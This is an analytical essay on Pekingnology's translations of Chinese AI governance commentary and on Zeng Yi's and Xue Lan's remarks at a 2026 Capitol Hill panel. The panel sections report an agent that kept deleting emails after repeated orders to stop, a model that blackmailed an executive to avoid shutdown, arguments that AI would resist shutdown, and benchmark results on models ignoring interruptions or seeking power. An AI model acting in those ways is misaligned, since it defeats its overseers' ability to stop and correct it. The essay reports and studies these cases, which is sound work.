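# Pekingnology's translations of Chinese expert commentary on AI governance and AI safety

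## The newsletter and the experts it translates

Pekingnology is an English-language newsletter about China, edited in Beijing by Zichen Wang, a former reporter for the state news agency Xinhua. It publishes translations of Chinese speeches, articles and interviews, along with transcripts of public events and the editors' own analysis. A small part of it covers how China regulates artificial intelligence, what the technology may do to jobs, whether people could lose control of it, and what governments should agree on. These questions fall under AI governance (the rules and institutions around AI) and AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm).

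Chinese scholars and former officials write about AI governance and AI safety, mostly in Chinese. Foreign readers who don't know the language depend on translators, and a few translated texts can come to represent "the Chinese view". The editor and his methods therefore matter when the translations are used as evidence of Chinese opinion.

### From Xinhua to a think tank

Wang earned his first degree at Shandong Economic University in 2011 and then spent more than eleven years at Xinhua, including 29 months in Brussels covering the European Union. He started Pekingnology in May 2020 as a personal project while working at Xinhua. By his own account, he started it from within the state apparatus and without official approval, at a time when Western readers were growing suspicious of anyone with a state background. Xinhua still employed him for two more years. *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*,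 a podcast page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credits him with many internal awards from Xinhua and the Chinese authorities. It also records that he toured the United States in autumn 2023 at the State Department's invitation.

In October 2022 he moved to the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank, and brought the newsletter with him under an agreement that keeps him as its editor. He took a year's leave from July 2024 to study for a master's degree in public policy at Princeton on a university fellowship. He has been CCG's deputy secretary-general since December 2025.

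CCG calls itself non-governmental, and the United Nations Economic and Social Council gives it consultative status as a non-governmental organisation. Henry Huiyao Wang and Mable Lu Miao founded and lead it. According to Zichen Wang, it has no budget from the Chinese government, so it relies on donations, grants and paid services to public and private clients. It does have official ties, however. A profile lists it as a founding member of a think-tank alliance that the Ministry of Finance set up, and as a talent research facility for a coordination group of the Communist Party's Central Committee. CCG takes no position on what Pekingnology publishes, but that disclaimer doesn't address what an editor at an organisation with such ties might prefer to leave out.

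The newsletter has a small, specialised readership. CSIS counted nearly 12,000 subscribers around the end of 2023, and *Zichen Wang*, a profile from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives nearly 20,000. Wang claims that it has the largest overseas following of any English newsletter based on the Chinese mainland, and that the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and Bloomberg, among others, have quoted it. He also edits The East is Read, a sister publication at CCG that draws mostly on mainland sources. Yuxuan Jia has been its associate editor since July 2023.

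### How a translation is made

Wang is open about using AI. For translations, a model often writes the first draft, which people then review, correct and edit. For commentary, he works out the points and the logic himself and has ChatGPT help write them up. He concedes that some readers can notice ChatGPT's influence in the prose.

It is hard to judge the quality of such drafts from outside. Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* that systematic assessment of translation by language models remains limited, partly because checking by human experts takes so long. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the human stage of Wang's process for assurance of quality.

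Sometimes the author also checks the translation. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University scholar whom Pekingnology features most often on AI, reviewed and revised the English of a speech he gave in 2026. Other authors have authorised a translation, which does not mean they checked it. A version the author has revised may reflect what he or she wants foreigners to read, which may differ slightly from what the Chinese audience heard. The Chinese text is therefore the better source for what Xue told colleagues in Beijing when the exact wording matters.

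The economist Shen Yan wrote in January 2026 about the troubles of the American AI boom, and both The East is Read and Peking University published English versions. *Three Warnings from the U.S. AI Dilemma* (Shen, 2026), the university's adaptation, says AI could trigger "profound socio-economic restructuring". In the same passage, *three warnings of the U.S.'s AI predicament* (Shen, 2026), the newsletter's translation, refers to "bigger social and economic change". The two versions agree in substance but differ in force, so it would be unwise to base an argument on an adjective in either.

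### The posts on AI

Three of the Pekingnology posts on AI translate recent Chinese policy texts. Cai (2026), in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, sets out an employment policy in a Party newspaper. Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, addresses an academic conference at Tsinghua. The third text is Xue's interview with People's Daily, which Pekingnology (2026) translated in full, including a passage in which he and the interviewer praise the Party's eagerness to learn.

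Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* is a different kind of evidence from the translations because it records, in the original English, what Xue and the AI researcher Zeng Yi said to a panel on Capitol Hill. They were speaking to Americans, though, and people adjust their words to their audience. The editors published the transcript after American newspapers and officials had attacked the event, and put the two Chinese speakers' remarks ahead of the full record. The post dates the panel to "last Friday (April 30)", but 30 April 2026 was a Thursday, and the later introduction to Xue's speech places the panel in May.

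In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, the editors Jia and Wang (2023) give their own reading of the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The one item on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, appears in a listing of Pekingnology's posts and covers remarks the chief executive of DeepSeek's parent fund made in 2020 about investing with AI.

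The East is Read carries Shen's article and two others. Cai's *theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026) adapts the introduction to his book on AI and the labour market. Xiao Qian's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* is a republished commentary rather than a translation, since it had already appeared in English in a Hong Kong newspaper. The table gives the date of the original text for translations and for the republished commentary.

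| Newsletter | Date | Speaker or writer | Office | Original outlet | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pekingnology | 13 July 2023 | Jia and Wang | Editors of the newsletter | Pekingnology | Editors' analysis |
| Pekingnology | 27 January 2025 (post) | Lu Zhengzhe | Chief executive, High-Flyer Quant | Remarks from 2020 | Company talk on AI in investing |
| Pekingnology | About 30 April 2026 | Xue Lan; Zeng Yi | Dean, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua; dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Panel of US Senator Bernie Sanders | Transcript of English remarks |
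| Pekingnology | 19 June 2026 | Cai | Former vice-president, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Study Times | Translation |
| Pekingnology | 30 July 2026 | Xue | As above | WeChat blog of a Tsinghua institute | Translation, revised by the speaker |
| Pekingnology | End of July 2026 | Xue Lan | As above | People's Daily | Translation of an interview |
| The East is Read | 22 January 2026 | Shen | Professor of economics, Peking University | China News Service | Translation, authorised |
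| The East is Read | 12 February 2026 | Cai | As above | WeChat blog of the China Finance 40 Forum | Translation, authorised |
| The East is Read | 23 April 2026 | Xiao | Deputy director, Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua | South China Morning Post | English commentary, republished |

The list may well be incomplete. A search found no post devoted to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, although Xue discusses it in his interview. It also found no post devoted to the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's statement of principles from October 2023, and nothing published after September 2026. The search on those last two points was incomplete, so such posts may exist. Links at the foot of other posts also lead to two essays missing from the table, one on AI and growth by Zhang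 Ming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one on AI and jobs by Zhang Dandan. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) identifies Zhang Dandan as vice-dean of Peking University's National School of Development.

Even a complete list of Pekingnology's translations on AI would be short compared with the rest of the newsletter. In June 2026, its front page had items on electric cars, trade with Europe and military activity in the western Pacific, but none on AI.

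### Who the speakers are

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar and dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua. He ran or helped run the university's school of public policy from 2000 to 2018. He also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and sits on a United Nations committee of experts on public administration. Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He told the Sanders panel that he had briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI.

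Cai Fang is a labour economist who held vice-ministerial rank at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main social science research body. He is still an academician, the academy's highest grade of scholar, and advises the World Bank on jobs. Xiao Qian works on international security at Tsinghua and is vice-dean of the AI governance institute that Xue leads. Shen Yan, like Zhang Dandan, belongs to the National School of Development.

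Where these people publish at home matters as much as their titles. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. An interview there means that its editors thought the speaker sound and worth hearing, but it does not announce policy. Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* also describes a conversation on the paper's theory page between Xue and professors from Peking and Fudan universities. Study Times has a narrower but perhaps more useful readership. The Central Party School, which trains senior Party and government officials, publishes it and ran Cai's article on the front page. His proposals thus reached people who might one day have to carry them out, though the placement does not show that the leadership has accepted them.

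Pekingnology's translations draw on a small, closely connected group of experts. Apart from the editors' analysis and the DeepSeek item, the seven posts are by or with five Chinese experts, all of whom work in Beijing. Xue appears in three of the seven and Cai in two, and four feature someone from Tsinghua. Xue and Xiao work in the same institute, and Xue and Zeng served together on the committee that drafted China's AI governance principles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among experts without such ties.

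The posts found include almost no laboratory heads. Lu Zhengzhe was talking about a hedge fund, three years before DeepSeek existed. Another newsletter, ChinaTalk, examines in detail the leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and investors in *The DeepSeek Thesis*. No serving security official appears. The only technical safety researcher is Zeng, whose institute has built a test suite covering 94 classes of AI threat. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three other scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who do not appear in the posts found. Open critics of the state's approach are also absent. One such critic, Yaqiu Wang (2026), argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models carry the Party's information controls abroad.

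This is partly because there is limited material to translate. Liang's views came out through a leak, and a translator of public texts can do little about people who don't publish. Fu Jie, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, that he was one of the few safety researchers in China. He said he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because of a lack of money.

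### Presentable voices

A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Wang, an editor at a Beijing think tank, picks experts who appeal to foreign audiences. He has spent much of his career explaining China to foreigners. CISS's *Bridging the Narrative* (2025), a podcast with Wang as a guest, included questions about why China's narrative remains marginal overseas and how to get it debated. CISS is Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, so Wang and at least one of his contributors share professional circles.

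Yet his newsletters do run awkward material. The June 2026 front page linked to an exposé of academic fraud and to a purported reply from China's top court on discrimination against gay and transgender people, which the editors marked as credible but unverified. The AI posts are less critical. Their most critical comment is probably the editors' own remark in 2023 that the Interim Measures would still seem heavily politicised by Western standards.

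The better defence is that the texts are public and readers can check them. The translations name the author and the outlet and print the Chinese title, and Xiao's commentary is also on Tsinghua's own website. This answers most worries about misquotation but not those about selection, because a reader can verify every line of Cai's article and still learn nothing about the articles that nobody translated.

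Readers need translators with other tastes for that, and there are several. CSIS's Interpret project pairs Chinese documents with analysts' comments. *Chinese Assessments of AI* is one such commentary, and the project's technology list includes a white paper from a government-linked research academy and a speech by a vice-minister of science, both closer to the state than anything in the table. But Interpret also chose Cai, in *怎样看待AI就业冲击?* ("How should we view AI's shock to employment?"). A Washington think tank and Wang, a Beijing editor, both picked Cai on the same subject, which suggests that his prominence is not an effect of Wang's taste.

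ChinAI, a translation newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, lets readers vote on essays. The essay translated in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* won by a landslide. It is an editorial from the journal Beijing Cultural Review that contrasts DeepSeek with American tech capital. Sinification, another translation newsletter, publishes similar commentary on grand strategy, such as *China's AI Strategy*, in which Di compares AI with the Industrial Revolution.

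The nearest counterpart on safety is the newsletter that Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, launched with *AI Safety in China #1*. Concordia says it takes no government or political money. The newsletter concentrates on extreme risks from the most capable models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists tests of whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests among Concordia's work by 2025. Pekingnology offers nothing so technical, and its strength is publishing long texts in full by senior figures whom Chinese officials also read.

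## Zeng Yi and Xue Lan on losing control of AI

The strongest warnings Pekingnology has published come from a panel on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026 about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. US Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the panel and questioned four researchers. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined from China, alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal. Nobody on the panel doubted that AI could escape human control, so Zeng and Xue did not have to defend that view.

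The newsletter dates the panel to 30 April, which was the date in Beijing. In Pekingnology's transcript, Sanders thanks his Chinese guests for being up at seven in the morning, which was seven in the evening on 29 April in Washington. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, also dates the recording to 29 April in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The later post wrongly puts the panel in May.

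### Two versions of what Xue said

Two weeks later, I-AIIG, the institute Xue leads at Tsinghua, published a second version of his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The two versions mostly match, but one difference changes the meaning. In the newsletter, Xue advises regulators to avoid heavy punishment "when it may not work", and in Tsinghua's version, "when nudge may work". The newsletter's wording is probably a mistake, since a transcriber could easily mishear the phrase and Tsinghua's wording better fits Xue's description of regulators who cooperate with companies.

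Tsinghua's version doesn't look like a verbatim record either. It includes a question from Sanders about geopolitical rivalry that the newsletter's full transcript lacks. It omits an exchange about children and social media, as well as Xue's remark that China recognises the risks of AI. The newsletter quotes him as saying that people must learn to "cope with" AI, but Tsinghua's version has "embrace". Most likely, the institute published the answers Xue had prepared. The newsletter is the better source for what he said aloud, except for the line on punishment.

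Neither version gives Xue's view on loss of control, because Sanders didn't ask for it. Sanders asked the other three whether the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20%, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no figure. Sanders then asked Xue about the international response. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a news report on the panel, says all four experts warned that current assessments may underestimate the risk, but Xue gives no such warning in either version.

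### Zeng's case against building superintelligence

Zeng's main argument is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. He told the panel that there is no scientific evidence that anyone can keep such a system safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do so. He doesn't claim to know that it would be hostile, but he puts the burden of proving it can be kept safe on those who want to build it.

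Zeng had given some reasons in February, in an interview with a People's Daily commentator that appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He thinks developers can deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models, but that superintelligence is harder. Developers now instil values largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail with a system whose thinking people can't follow. He also fears that a small mismatch between a very capable system's goals and human values could become catastrophic once the system acted on it.

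One objection is that evidence of safety usually comes from building and testing things, so demanding it beforehand could stop the work permanently. Judging by the February interview, Zeng would reply that some mistakes are irreversible. Zeng's demand is more reasonable for superintelligence than for most technologies, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but people disagree about whether anyone could withdraw a superintelligence.

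Zeng also thinks AI could be dangerous before it reaches superintelligence. Companies encourage people to believe that current AI understands them, or even has feelings. Zeng says this misunderstanding could bring catastrophe, because people will trust a system without knowing how it might hurt them. He recalled a journalist who refused to believe him when he said that AI has no emotions.

### How people lose control

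Sanders asked how AI could become independent of human control, and Zeng named two conditions. People may hand decisions over to AI, and they may be unable to tell whether, when or how to step in because the system works too fast or its behaviour is too hard to understand. With the first language models, a person still read the output and decided what to do with it, but this is changing.

Krueger gave the example of a Meta researcher who asked an AI agent to clean up an inbox. The agent started deleting all the emails and carried on while the researcher repeatedly told it to stop. The researcher could see what was going wrong, so Zeng's second condition wasn't met. His account leaves out cases like this, where people see the need to step in but the system doesn't obey. Krueger argues that a system with the wrong goal and enough power would resist shutdown because it can't pursue the goal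 once it is off.

The difference affects the remedy. Zeng wants people to keep making the important decisions, and gives nuclear weapons as an example. That helps if the problem is how people delegate, but it helps less if the problem is the system's goals, especially when companies are building agents so that people can delegate to them.

### Ninety-four classes of threat

Zeng also cited his institute's test suite, which can be checked more closely than anything else he said because a paper describes it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with Zeng as a senior author, divides AI risk into 94 dimensions. Thirty concern harmful content, such as privacy violations and hate. Five concern agents, including whether they stop when told to. Another 35 cover scientific misuse, robots, social manipulation, the environment and catastrophic risk, and the last 24 cover particular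 industries.

They tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies. For most categories another model, GPT-4o, judged each answer, and the score is the share it rated unsafe. In some categories they also tried five "jailbreaks", standard prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The models did well on ordinary harmful content, where 17 of the 18 models listed gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time without jailbreaks. On catastrophic risks, the average share of unsafe answers ranged from 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

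Two of the tests directly concern control. In one, a person interrupts a model during a long task, and testers check whether it complies. In the other, testers ask the model about scenarios in which it could gather resources or resist shutdown. The table shows the share of unsafe results on each test for selected models.

| Model | Ignores interruption | Seeks power or resists control |
|---|---|---|
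| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 100% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 50% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 7% |

A model's score on one test barely predicts its score on the other. GPT-5.2, for example, gave no power-seeking answers but ignored every interruption. Perhaps a model's answers about power don't reliably predict whether it will stop when told to, or perhaps one of the tests doesn't measure what it should. The power-seeking scores mostly move in steps of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test had only about 30 questions, and GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested.

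The numbers also fit badly with the paper's conclusion that risks such as power-seeking grow non-linearly as models gain autonomy. The power-seeking test doesn't vary a model's autonomy, and in several families the newer model did much better. The unsafe share fell from 43% for GPT-4o to zero for GPT-5.2, and from 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 10% for Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmark is useful evidence that current safeguards are patchy, but it can't support a forecast about superintelligence.

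Zeng drew a further conclusion from it on the panel. He said that all 94 classes have a counterpart in human society, and that AI is therefore "a mirror" that learns bad behaviour from human data and reproduces it. Many of the classes do have an obvious human counterpart, such as bluffing or flattery, but others, such as a program copying itself onto other computers, fit less well. Even a close counterpart doesn't show that AI learned the behaviour from human data, because the tests score behaviour and can't show where it came from.

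Tegmark had just described a rival explanation from the researcher Steve Omohundro. Almost twenty years ago, Omohundro predicted that a sufficiently clever AI with any goal would try to avoid shutdown, since shutdown would prevent it from reaching the goal. Tegmark's evidence was an experiment in which an AI learned that an executive was about to switch it off, found emails about his affair and threatened to expose him. Zeng took the same experiment as proof that AI uses human weaknesses against humans. The experiment fits both explanations, since the model might have learned blackmail from human writing and still have had its own reason to use it. Cleaning up the data would remove much of the danger if Zeng is right, but the AI would still have a motive to avoid shutdown if Omohundro is right.

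### A kind superintelligence

The mirror also explains why Zeng is more hopeful than Krueger, who expects people to struggle to get the basic resources they need to survive alongside superintelligence. Sanders read out Zeng's best-known warning, that a superintelligence may see humans the way humans see ants. Zeng replied that people could change what the mirror reflects. If they treated animals better, they might teach AI to be "super altruistic", and humans, AI and other species could live together in what he called a symbiotic society. In the China Daily interview, he said that a superintelligence should develop its own empathy and moral intuition, because values and rules imposed by people won't be enough.

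The hope for an altruistic superintelligence is the weakest part of his case, at least by his own standard. He asks for scientific evidence that superintelligence can be safe, but gives no evidence that it can be kind. He also insists that current AI only processes information and has no real understanding, so an altruistic version depends on a breakthrough that he hopes for but can't describe. It is also unclear that treating animals better would change a model's behaviour, given how much of the existing record shows people treating them badly. But he presents altruism as an opportunity, and still wants work on superintelligence to stop until there is evidence that it is safe.

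### What Gödel and Turing proved

Zeng told the panel that a 100% safe AI may be impossible, and he called this a scientific fact that follows from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics into a formal system that was consistent (it never proves a contradiction), complete (it can prove or refute every statement) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can tell which statements are provable). In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a machine could list, has statements it can neither prove nor refute, and can't prove its own consistency. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Zeng said that completeness, decidability and consistency do not hold, but he isn't quite right about consistency, because nobody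 has shown that arithmetic is inconsistent.

Turing's reasoning does apply to safety. Suppose a checker could correctly label every program safe or unsafe. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then does harm if the verdict is "safe" and nothing if it is "unsafe". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

But that only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. Some programs are easy to prove harmless, such as one that prints "no" and stops. Gödel's and Turing's results still allow a more modest checker that returns "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" the rest of the time. Developers could agree to run only programs that pass, and they could choose designs that are easier to verify.

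The other panellists had better reasons for doubt. Tegmark pointed out that developers grow today's models from data and computing power rather than programming the intelligence in. He said he had given up studying their inner workings because AI's power is growing faster than anyone's understanding of it. Krueger said researchers can't yet check whether a model has the goals its makers intended. A proof would also need an exact definition of "safe" for a system that acts among people, and there isn't an agreed one. These reasons support Zeng's practical advice to make AI as safe as possible before going further, but they depend on current methods, and better methods could change them.

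### Xue's three kinds of risk

Three months after the panel, in the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue divided the risks of AI into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, meaning AI's impact on different parts of society. He called loss of control "the most concerning". He said the first two kinds of risk had already begun to emerge, while systemic risk was only starting to appear because society hadn't yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

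Xue doesn't say why loss of control worries him most. He comes closest at the end of the interview, where he describes an AI that keeps improving itself without further help from human engineers. Nobody could then know how capable it might become. His reasoning may be that a government can still respond to misuse or job losses, even if it responds late, but may not be able to respond to a system that people can no longer correct. This is a reconstruction, but it fits what he says elsewhere, including his repeated complaint that governance lags behind technology.

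Xue accepts the popular description of people and AI as partners, with neither as the other's master. But when the interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, suggested that a partner would count as an agent in its own right, Xue answered that humanity must keep ultimate control. He also said that people must never delegate value judgements to AI. Zeng is less strict about human control. He asked the Sanders panel whether humans would stay at "the top of the pyramid" or evolve together with AI. A machine with moral intuitions of its own might well overrule its makers, which Xue's principle wouldn't allow.

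Xue raised the idea of a pause himself, saying that a growing number of people in the industry wonder whether it is time for one. When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't answer and turned to self-improving AI. Yang remarked that humans would be out of the loop, and Xue said this stage "must be avoided". He seems to want a limit before that point, but he didn't call for an immediate halt. He also didn't say who would enforce the limit or how anyone would know it was close. These omissions matter, since Krueger had told the Sanders panel that leading companies already use AI to write almost all of their code and are trying to automate AI research.

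### Who signed the superintelligence statement

Zeng has gone further than Xue in public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark founded, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and now has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement would lift the ban only after there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientific consensus doesn't require the mathematical proof that Zeng thinks impossible.

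Zeng almost certainly signed the statement, and Xue probably did. On the panel, Zeng said that Tegmark, Xue and he had raised it "all together", and Xue, who spoke after him, didn't correct him. The published announcements name other Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter lists Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. MIRI lists Zeng as a signatory of two earlier appeals, the 2023 letter calling for a pause and that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. If Xue did sign, he didn't mention it in People's Daily when the conversation turned to a pause.

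### Whether the leadership shares the worry

Chinese leaders have used similar language. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the country's seven top officials, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In the passage that MIRI quotes, Ding attributes the danger to rivalry without rules and doesn't mention machines escaping control. Xi Jinping was more direct at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he called for better measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws and warning systems to keep AI "always under human control". China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had already raised the theme in 2023, when he told the Security Council that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments".

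MIRI collected these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, but news reports of Xi's speech give a different impression. The Edge Singapore opened with Xi's praise for China's low-cost AI and his call for a more open technological order, then added that he wanted safety risks contained. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described the speech as AI diplomacy that challenges American dominance.

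Outside researchers have found signs that the concern goes beyond speeches. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in its review of 2024, notes that the year's most important Party meeting made AI safety oversight a national priority, grouping it with biological security and natural disasters. A talk on *AI Policy in China* adds that the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, stress preventing risks in advance. In September 2026, a headline in *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

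Some of this may reflect the scholars' own influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's national AI safety body, founded that year, to a small group of scientists who began worrying in the late 2010s, and it describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xi's remarks about loss of control are therefore not independent support for Xue's view, and may instead show that Xue and his colleagues have been persuasive.

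Policy has so far leaned towards development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found in 2025 that legislators were in no rush to pass an AI law, and that the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not the emerging risks of the most capable models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the final statement that China signed at the Paris summit in February 2025 mainly promoted AI development. The ban that Zeng supports would require Chinese companies to stop short of a certain level of capability, and none of the official statements above commits any company to do so.

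The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is probably closer to the official position than anything Zeng told the Sanders panel. Zeng co-led the report and Xue contributed, along with staff from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and several state-linked institutes, although it doesn't represent the views of any individual contributor. It ranks crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes catastrophic risks, including loss of control, as still "insufficiently understood". For dangers that would be hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, capability thresholds set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for limiting what a deployed AI system may do.

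## Xue Lan and Cai Fang on regulation, jobs and social adaptation

China's binding AI rules mostly concern services that people already use, and hardly cover superintelligence. Pekingnology's earliest post on AI, from 13 July 2023, analyses the best known of these rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI. Jia and Wang wrote it on the day the measures came out. They found the final text much more supportive of the industry than the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had published in April.

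| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No exemption for non-public uses | Exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Required before a service opens to the public | Required only of services able to guide public opinion or mobilise society, with no explicit "before" |
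| Real-name registration | Providers must demand it of users | Clause deleted |
| Banned discrimination | Race, nationality, gender | Adds belief, region, age, occupation, health and others |
| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC and six others |

The exemption matters a good deal to business, since a bank can run a chatbot for its own staff outside the measures. The new issuing agencies include the state planning commission and the science ministry, which both have reasons to want the industry to grow. But the political rules still require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that, for example, incites subversion or damages the national image. CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

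The relief on assessments that the editors inferred depended on how CAC read the phrase about guiding public opinion, which could easily cover a chatbot that answers millions of people. Deleting a duty from one regulation also doesn't remove similar duties elsewhere in Chinese law, so the editors may have been wrong to suggest that people could now technically use the services anonymously.

Later practice mostly supports their reading. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan (2026), an American researcher who regularly talks to China's AI policy community, writes that CAC greatly watered down the rules and has reportedly become more accommodating, offering to help companies comply. He attributes this to ChatGPT, which he says shifted the leadership's attention from control to catching up. He warns that some of his account is hearsay. Chinese legal experts writing in *Science*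 also describe the rules as friendly to innovation, because they target service providers and exempt research and open-source releases. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, their co-authors include staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, so some of them were assessing their own regulator.

Lenient rules can become stricter, though. Sheehan writes that officials barely enforced a 2021 regulation requiring labels on AI-generated content, but that detailed labeling requirements followed in autumn 2025. In Pekingnology's transcript of the Sanders panel, Zeng Yi describes new measures from ten ministries on AI that imitates people, including restrictions on emotionally close interactions with children. The editors were right about the direction in 2023, but the leniency applied to companies and not to political speech.

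### A national law, promised since 2023

China still has no national AI law, though the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reports that the State Council then planned to submit a draft to the legislature in 2024. The effort faded, and a lawyers' guide from Chambers describes a turn towards governing AI within existing law. In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research and promises better oversight, but Concordia found no new binding duties for developers in it.

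The language became firmer in 2026, when the cabinet's legislative plan promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI. Phoebe Zhang's *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future* reported this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law, although a draft had already been planned for 2024. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reports that on 3 November an official of the planning commission again promised faster work, but it gives no date for a draft.

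The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University support this order in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They favour rules for particular sectors first, because the risks differ so much between industries, and a general law once conditions allow. For example, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which legislators reviewed in August, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. But Zhi and Dai also want to move some existing rules, including those on security assessments, from administrative regulations into higher-level law to give them more authority.

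### Agile governance

Xue Lan explained to the Sanders panel the theory behind this piecemeal approach, which he calls agile governance. He argues that because regulation is always slower than technology, governments should act quickly, accept some gaps and fix them later, rather than try to be accurate and comprehensive. Officials and companies should look for risks together instead of trying to outwit each other. Regulators, he says, should prefer nudges to heavy punishment unless the public interest is clearly in danger.

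He pairs it with what he calls adaptive governance, which means building the system in layers and learning along the way. China began with general principles, then passed laws on data, personal information and cybersecurity, and later wrote rules, such as the Interim Measures, for particular technologies. Companies added voluntary safety commitments, which they updated at a Shanghai conference in 2025.

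Similar ideas appear in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan notes that it endorses "sandbox" regulation, which usually means supervised trials, and "trigger-based" regulation, under which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears.

Acting early and patching later works when mistakes are visible and someone can fix them. It suits labelling rules better than loss of control, which Xue considers the most concerning risk. In the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated, he says that advance preparation is essential and that past experience is no guide to new problems. He doesn't explain how this fits with learning by doing. Regulators could combine the two by using agile rules for ordinary products and setting firm limits in advance for dangerous capabilities. The World Internet Conference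 report he contributed to recommends much the same.

Cooperation also has a weakness. Companies know more about their models than regulators do, and a company that expects only a mild response has less to fear from hiding a problem. Xue's exception for clear danger doesn't help until the regulator knows about the danger.

### What the car needed

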